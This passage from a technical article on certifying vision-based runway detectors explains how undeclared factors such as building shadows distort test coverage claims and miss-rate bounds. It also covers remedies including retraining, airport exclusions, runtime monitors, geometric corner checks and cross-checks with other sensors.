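The 12.6% estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 60 images. With 18 misses in 60, the 95% interval for the miss rate with shadows is about 19% to 43%, so the rate at the new airport could be about 8% to 18%. The calculation also assumes that the new airport's shadows are as difficult for the detector as those in the test.

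Checking each cell separately does not reliably reveal the problem. If each image has a 2% chance of including the shadow, the chance that a cell's 50 images include none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so about 22 of the 60 cells would contain no example. The expected miss rate in those cells would be about 1%, however the detector handles shadows. If shadows are concentrated in certain cells, such as those at close range, more of the other cells will have none.

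If the shadow were a declared parameter, a distribution check would find the difference between its target share of 40% and its observed share of 2%. The KL divergence would be about 0.90, which fails the threshold that Stefani and colleagues suggest. But the shadow is undeclared, so no one calculates the divergence.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose instead that the detector finds the runway in all 3,000 images. This does not prove that its miss rate is zero. If the true rate is *e* and the images are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* images is (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

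*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

The upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.1% for the mixture in the test set, based on all 3,000 images, and about 4.9% for the 60 images with shadows. At the airport where 40% of approaches have the shadow, the test can rule out only miss rates above about 2%, which is roughly 20 times the bound for the test mixture.

| Images | Number | Misses | 95% upper bound |
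|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| With the shadow | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| One cell | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |

To support a bound of 0.1% for shadows alone, the developers would need about 3,000 images with shadows. If they sampled at random and 2% of images had shadows, they would have to collect about 150,000 images. Looking for airports and times of day with long shadows, or creating the shadows in a simulator, would take much less work. But if they add these images to the test set, they have to report the results separately or reweight them, because the new mixture doesn't match the original.

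All of these bounds assume independent images, but as with the intervention tests, images of the same airport tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 20 airports, with 150 from each, and the results within an airport have a correlation of 0.1. The images then provide about as much information as 189 independent ones, and the bound for the whole test set rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%.

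If the 60 shadow images come evenly from six of these airports, they count as about 32 independent images, and their bound rises from 4.9% to about 9%. If they all come from one airport, the bound is roughly 29%. These figures are approximate, but a claim should state the number of airports as well as the number of images because the bound depends on both.

This correction is not possible for a factor that nobody has identified, because *e*₁ and *w* are both unknown. The variation between held-out airports then gives a rough idea of how much the failure rate may change.

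### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Zouzou and colleagues applied a method called *conformal prediction* to runway detection. It adds a margin to the predicted boxes so that they contain the whole runway with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The MLEAP Consortium also recommends conformal prediction as one of several analyses to use alongside generalisation bounds. A simple version works as follows:

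1. Set aside 999 labelled images, called calibration images, that played no part in training.
2. For each image, measure the smallest number of pixels by which the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box.
3. Sort these 999 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 950th.
4. Enlarge every future box by that number of pixels on each side.

If the next image is of the same kind as the calibration images, the margin it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 numbers, so the chance that its rank is 950 or lower is at least 95%. This holds for any detector and any distribution of errors, although a poor detector will need larger margins.

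The condition that the new image is of the same kind as the calibration images is called *exchangeability*. Formally, every ordering of the calibration images and the new image must be equally likely. A change in the mixture breaks this condition, because a new image from an airport with many shadows is more likely to contain a shadow than a calibration image is.

Suppose 2% of the calibration images have shadows. The enlarged box contains the whole runway in 95.5% of images without shadows and 70.5% of those with them. Over the calibration mixture, this gives

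0.98 × 95.5% + 0.02 × 70.5% = 95%.

The method has delivered what it promised. At the airport where 40% of approaches have the shadow, the figure is

0.60 × 95.5% + 0.40 × 70.5% = 85.5%.

The share of boxes that cut off part of the runway has risen from 5% to 14.5% with the same margin. The formula is the same as for the miss rate because the conformal guarantee is also an average over the mixture.

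Developers can calculate a separate margin for images with shadows if they have enough examples and the system can recognise the shadow in flight. They can also recalibrate on images from the new airport. Neither approach helps with an unnoticed factor that appears after calibration. No margin helps when the detector misses the runway completely, because there is no box to enlarge, so a claim based on this method also has to include the miss rate.

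### Wording an honest coverage claim

A claim for the 60-cell example might read: "The test data cover 100% of the ODD, and the detector misses 1.6% of runways." Both parts are true, but together they suggest that the miss rate applies everywhere in the ODD. A better claim would list the parameters, the mixture, the invariances tested and the factors left untested. The numbers in the version below come from the example, and the other details are made up.

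| Part of the claim | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Parameters | "The test set for detector version 4.2 has 50 images in each of 60 cells, defined by distance, descent angle and roll. It covers every combination of these bins. This does not imply coverage of any other condition." |
| Mixture | "The 3,000 images come from 20 held-out airports and one camera model. A building's shadow crosses the runway in 2% of them, at six airports. Green fields surround the runway in 70%." |
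| Result | "The detector missed 47 runways (1.6%). It missed 18 of 60 with a shadow and 29 of 2,940 without one. The overall rate applies only to this mixture. At an airport where 40% of approaches have such a shadow, we expect a rate of about 13%." |
| Invariances tested | "Changing the fields from green to brown changed the miss rate by less than the margin of one percentage point, which we set in advance. The 95% interval allows for images from the same airport. We did not combine this change with others." |
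| Factors untested | "We have not tested snow on the runway, pale concrete in sand, worn markings or other cameras. There may be further factors that we have not identified." |

The mixture is the part developers are most likely to omit, because the ODD doesn't require them to record it. They can measure some of it afterwards by labelling a random sample of the test images. If the images were independent, a sample of 300 would estimate the 70% share of green fields to within about five percentage points. The same sample would contain only about six images with shadows, so rare factors need a larger sample or a deliberate search.

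"Not tested" also needs a consistent meaning. A factor that appears in only a few test images doesn't support a useful bound, and neither does one that is absent. The developers could set a minimum number of images and airports for each factor and list any factor that falls short as untested. If the minimum were 60 independent images, a factor that just met it with no failures would have an upper bound of 4.9% on its failure rate.

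The claim should also give the detector version. After retraining, the 60 cells will still be full, but the developers have to remeasure the miss rates and retest the invariances.

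## Responding to an undeclared factor once it is found

When a test shows that an undeclared factor makes a runway detector worse, the developers can respond in five ways. Some work only on factors that people have identified, so most landing systems will need a combination.

| Response | What it requires | Can it act on a factor nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the factor in the ODD | A way to measure it before or during the approach | No |
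| Train the dependence away | Images in which the factor varies | Only by luck, if varied data happen to include it |
| Exclude the condition or the airport | A measurement for a condition, or only a name for an airport | Yes for an airport with poor results, no for a condition |
| Monitor in flight | A signal that changes when the detector is likely to fail | Sometimes, depending on the monitor |
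| Add an independent check | Known geometry or another sensor | Yes, if the wrong output conflicts with the check |

### Declaring the factor

A declared parameter is useful only if someone can find out its value in time. Airport records list the pavement material, airport reports include snow, and the date, time and location determine the sun's position. Glare from a wet taxiway is much harder to predict.

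Even a simple parameter can require extra data. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone from the German Aerospace Center that looks for people on a landing site. Its detector has an ODD of 20 to 50 metres above the ground, but satellite navigation measures height above a mathematical model of the Earth. Checking whether the drone is inside the ODD therefore requires a terrain map.

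Each new factor with two values also doubles the number of cells. The 60 cells in the earlier example become 120 with one such factor and 61,440 with ten. At 50 images per cell, adding ten factors increases the test set from 3,000 images to about 3.1 million.

Developers can reduce the number of combinations by removing impossible ones, or by covering only pairs of values. The original three parameters have 47 pairs of values, and adding ten two-valued factors raises the total to only 467. But pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together, such as low sun, pale concrete and sand. It therefore makes sense to declare only factors that have a strong effect and whose frequency differs between airports.

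### Training the dependence away

Retraining suits factors that are common or that nobody can measure in flight. Developers add images in which the factor varies independently of the runway, with shadows at many angles, for example, or land in many colours. The LARD 2.0 experiments with several image sources showed that varied training data can help a great deal.

But the improvement may not extend to every condition. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, retrained TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system, on images from situations in which it had steered off the runway. The set of starting states that led to failure shrank by 20%. However, at Atlanta, an airport missing from the added images, some starting states that had been safe led to failure after retraining. The aircraft also still left the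 runway where another runway joins it. In the earlier TaxiNet study, too, retraining removed the dependence on time of day but left a failure at an intersection.

Retraining can also create a new shortcut. If developers paste runways onto random backgrounds, every runway has a cut edge, and the detector may learn to rely on that edge. Random backgrounds also remove the context that distinguishes a distant runway from a motorway, so the detector might miss distant runways or mistake some motorways for runways. As a compromise, developers could randomise backgrounds only in close-range images, and change the land's colour but not its layout in distant ones.

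Retraining also changes the model's predictions, and Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* that changing a validated model's predictions may require renewed evaluation or certification. For this reason, the Airbus-led team added its uncertainty estimates to a finished network without altering the network's predictions.

### Excluding the condition or the airport

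To exclude a condition, such as a sun less than 10° above the horizon, developers need the same measurement they would need to declare it. They can exclude an airport without measuring anything, so they can do it as soon as they see poor results, before they know the cause.

The detector can also be limited to certain places. Torens and colleagues used a geofence, a virtual boundary, to keep their drone over one airfield, where they could assume a uniform background. They did not need parameters for trees, streets or cars, because the boundary kept these out of the images.

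A geographic boundary doesn't account for changes in season, light or paint condition, so an airport that passes in summer may fail in winter. Excluding one airport also leaves the same factor unaddressed at others. Because every exclusion rules out some landings, airlines will press for narrow exclusions, which require a better understanding of the cause.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside the detector in flight and rejects its output when something seems wrong. Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine:

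- *ODD monitors* compare the declared parameters with their limits, using data from other sensors.
- *Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors* compare the image with the training images.
- *Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors* examine the network's internal values or its output for signs of an error.

An ODD monitor cannot react to an undeclared factor, and OOD and OMS monitors can do so only if the factor changes something they measure.

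Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind with a detector trained on LARD. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing approach cone, and the OOD monitor checked brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content. To build the OMS monitor, the team collected values from one of the network's final layers for correct detections, grouped similar ones, and recorded the range of each value within each group. The monitor rejects a detection if its values fall outside every group's ranges.

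The figures in the table are derived from their results on 2,212 unaltered test images. "Failures caught" is the share of the detector's failures that the monitors rejected.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Failures caught | Failure rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 27.7% | 37% | 17.6% |
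| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of images with an uncaught failure fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors also rejected 31.1% of the test set even though the detector had handled those images correctly. Most of the reduction in uncaught failures came from rejecting so many images. A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the failures, and the ODD and OOD monitors did little better than that. Results on the accepted images were almost as likely to be wrong as results without monitors.

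On most of the altered images, the OMS monitor caught far fewer failures than the OOD monitor. With the strongest noise, it caught only 6% of failures. This may be because the monitor examines detections, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses the runway.

Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. Their study used a small detector trained on 22 runways, and a better detector would probably give different figures.

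### A flight-tested monitor

Torens and colleagues flew their drone twelve times, all but the first over mannequins, and varied its height, speed and camera angle. On the 587 images they labelled, out of 6,993, the detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51. On the labelled images inside the ODD, these were 0.96 and 0.87. Checking declared parameters can therefore help a great deal, although the size of the gain depends on how far the other flights went outside the limits. One was at 80 metres, and two had the camera tilted by 45°.

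On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens. The ODD had no parameter for a dirty lens, and the images' brightness, saturation and entropy stayed close to normal. But the edge measure, which is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply, was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the flights inside the ODD. A monitor that measured only the other three properties would probably have missed the tape.

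Developers are more likely to catch unusual images if they measure several properties and look for odd combinations of values. Torens and colleagues suggest the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average of the training data while accounting for correlations between properties. This could flag an image with unusually few edges for its brightness, even if both values are normal on their own.

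### Failure detectors for TaxiNet

A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built one for TaxiNet in three steps:

1. They calculated which starting positions and headings would lead the aircraft off the runway, for three runways at two times of day and with two kinds of cloud cover.
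2. They generated 240,000 images from these conditions and labelled each one by whether the aircraft would leave the runway from there.
3. They trained a second network to predict the label from the image.

The labels describe what happens to the aircraft, not how large TaxiNet's error is. The controller can recover from some large errors, but some small ones build up until the aircraft leaves the runway.

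Whenever the second network predicted a failure, the aircraft slowed slightly, and repeated warnings could bring it to a stop. In one test condition, this cut the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. A later version by Chakraborty and colleagues reached 14.83%, though they calculated the failing states differently.

The later version also used conformal prediction to set a warning threshold meant to catch at least 99.5% of failures in images like those used for calibration. The monitor caught about 98% to 99% of failures at Newark and 99.9% at San Francisco, neither of which was a training airport. At San Francisco, however, false alarms lowered its overall accuracy from about 83% to 71%.

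Both versions of the failure detector missed failures on a runway with yellow lines, which confused TaxiNet and did not appear on any training runway. A learned failure detector can therefore have the same gap in its training data as the system it monitors. The response to a detected failure also has to suit the phase of flight. An aircraft on the ground can slow down and stop, but one on approach has to switch to other guidance or go around.

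### Checking the geometry of the runway

An independent check compares the output with something other than the image. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the runway's known shape. They adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals:

1. A network predicts the position of each runway corner in the image and a standard deviation for each coordinate.
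2. The system finds the aircraft pose that best fits the corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that pose.
4. It divides each remaining difference by its standard deviation, then squares and adds the results.
5. It rejects the output if the total is too large.

Four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, leaving two spare measurements. If the network's uncertainties are right, the total averages 2 and exceeds 13.8 in only about one in 1,000 images. The paper's printed algorithm reverses the final comparison and would reject the best fits, so anyone implementing it should follow the explanation in the text.

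The check does not depend on why a corner is wrong. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and no aircraft position could make all four corners fit. Valentin and colleagues then introduced the same error in all their validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those without the error. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of error. The validation images also came from a random split, so the network had probably seen most of the runways in training.

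With only two spare measurements, many errors can pass as a different pose. If all the corner errors are perfectly correlated, the check cannot detect them. A shadow could cause something close to this. Suppose an aircraft is 280 metres before the threshold of a runway 3,000 metres long and 45 metres wide, and a shadow makes the network place both near corners 60 metres too far along the runway. With the LARD 2.0 camera, the result looks almost the same as the runway seen from 340 metres away. The far end is only about 0.2 pixels wider than it would be from there, well below the typical uncertainty of one pixel. The corners therefore pass the check, but the calculated position is wrong by 60 metres.

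The check also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates. If an unfamiliar image makes them too large, the check will accept bad corners. If the detector misses the runway, there are no corners to check, although the system can at least detect that it has no guidance.

### Comparing the result with other sensors

A satellite position accurate to a few metres would reveal the 60-metre error. Like the geometric check, this comparison works whatever caused the error, because a shadow on the runway does not affect the satellite signal.

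Comparing two positions is different from combining them. Klushyn and colleagues describe a landing system that combines vision with other navigation sensors and gives more weight to measurements with less uncertainty. In fog at Charlotte, their vision model failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimates did not consistently reflect these failures.

In a simplified example, vision puts the aircraft 10 metres to the side of the centreline, while another sensor correctly puts it on the centreline with a standard deviation of 3 metres. If vision reports a standard deviation of 1 metre, the combined estimate is 9 metres off. If it reports 10 metres, the combined estimate is 0.8 metres off. Comparing the two positions first would reveal the conflict even with the overconfident 1-metre figure, because a 10-metre difference is more than three times the combined standard deviation of 3.2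 metres.

The comparison fails if the other sensor is unavailable or wrong. A vision system meant to take over when satellite signals are jammed will lose this check when the check matters most. The same factor may also affect both sensors. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with cameras on the nose and both wings to keep an aircraft aligned after touchdown. Three cameras protect against dirt on one lens, but a shadow across the runway may appear in all three.

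For some systems, developers can correct every known error in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for aircraft collision avoidance by comparing a network with a full table of correct answers and storing the cases it gets wrong, which the system looks up during flight. This works because the inputs form a finite grid of a few variables, but nobody could compile such a table for camera images.

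### A decision procedure, with a shadow at one airport

The steps below put the quick, broad responses first and replace them with narrower ones as the developers learn more.

1. Exclude the affected airport while the investigation continues.
2. Measure the factor's effect with an intervention test. If the effect is within the margin, record it and lift the exclusion.
3. Find out where else the factor occurs.
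4. If someone can determine the factor in time, replace the airport exclusion with a declared parameter or a narrower exclusion.
5. If that still costs too many landings, retrain the detector and repeat the tests for all other factors.
6. Test which of the remaining failures the monitors and independent checks catch.
7. Update the coverage claim.

Suppose a detector does badly at an airport where a hangar 30 metres high stands beside the threshold, 150 metres from the runway edge. The system can tolerate a miss rate of 2%. All the performance figures here are invented.

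The developers exclude the airport and recreate it in a simulator. The detector misses 30% of runways with a hangar's shadow and 1% without it, so the shadow is the cause. They then search building records and find eight more airports where a shadow could reach the runway threshold.

At the first airport, the shadow can reach the runway only when the sun is less than about 11° above the horizon and on the hangar's side. Crews can look up these times in advance. Cloud may remove the shadow but cannot create one, so it is safe to treat every such period as shadowed. These periods contain 6% of the approaches. Without an exclusion, the average miss rate would be

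0.06 × 30% + 0.94 × 1% = 2.7%.

The developers exclude only these periods, and the airport keeps 94% of its approaches. They do the same calculation for the other eight airports.

The airline wants the remaining 6% too, so the developers retrain the detector with more shadows. The miss rate falls to 4% with the shadow but rises to 1.2% without it. The average is now about 1.4%, which is below the limit, but the exclusion stays in place because a crew that lands in low sun still faces a miss rate of 4%. To lift it after another round of training, the developers would need to test the detector on about 150 independent images with shadows and find no misses, which would put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at 2%.

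Developers have to check the corner positions, because a detector that finds the runway may still place the threshold at the edge of a shadow. A geometric check could miss this error, so landings in low sun should also require agreement with another position sensor.

### When to stop searching for factors

A search for undeclared factors has no natural end, so the developers should set a stopping rule beforehand. A reasonable rule has two conditions:

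- The developers have tested, excluded or listed as untested every factor from the audit.
- The current detector meets its tolerance at every airport in a fresh random sample that played no part in training or in the search.

The second condition covers factors without names, because it judges only the results. If none of the sampled airports fails, the sample size limits the share of unacceptable airports in the whole population:

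| Airports in the sample, all acceptable | 95% upper bound on the share of unacceptable airports |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |

If the system fails at one airport, the developers resume the search. After the repair, they need a new sample, because they used the old one to improve the system. Each airport also needs enough independent approaches to judge the system fairly, spread over the seasons and cameras the claim covers.

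Even a bound of 2% allows up to 20 unacceptable airports among 1,000. The rule therefore identifies when further searching is likely to find little, and the monitors and independent checks have to deal with what remains. If they cannot, the system should be limited to airports that have passed individually.

### In-service data that should reopen the search

The developers should resume the search after any of these events:

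- The detector fails in a way that no known factor explains.
- Disagreements between vision and other sensors cluster at one airport, in one season or on one type of camera.
- Monitors reject far more images at one airport than elsewhere.
- The airport resurfaces or repaints the runway, or puts up a building near it.
- The operator changes the camera or its software.

Retraining calls for new tests as well.

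For rejections, the developers can set a numerical trigger. If monitors normally interrupt 1% of approaches, about two interruptions are normal in 200 approaches to one airport, and a trigger of seven or more would be reached by chance less than 0.5% of the time. With 100 airports under review, there would be a false alarm in roughly every second period of 200 approaches per airport, few enough to investigate each one.

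These responses depend on good records. Torens and colleagues note that, under EASA's guidance, developers should provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The records should include the images and the detector's output as well as the outcome of the landing, since a pilot or another sensor may have corrected the detector's error. People should also label a random sample of ordinary approaches, because monitors and cross-checks record only the failures they detect.
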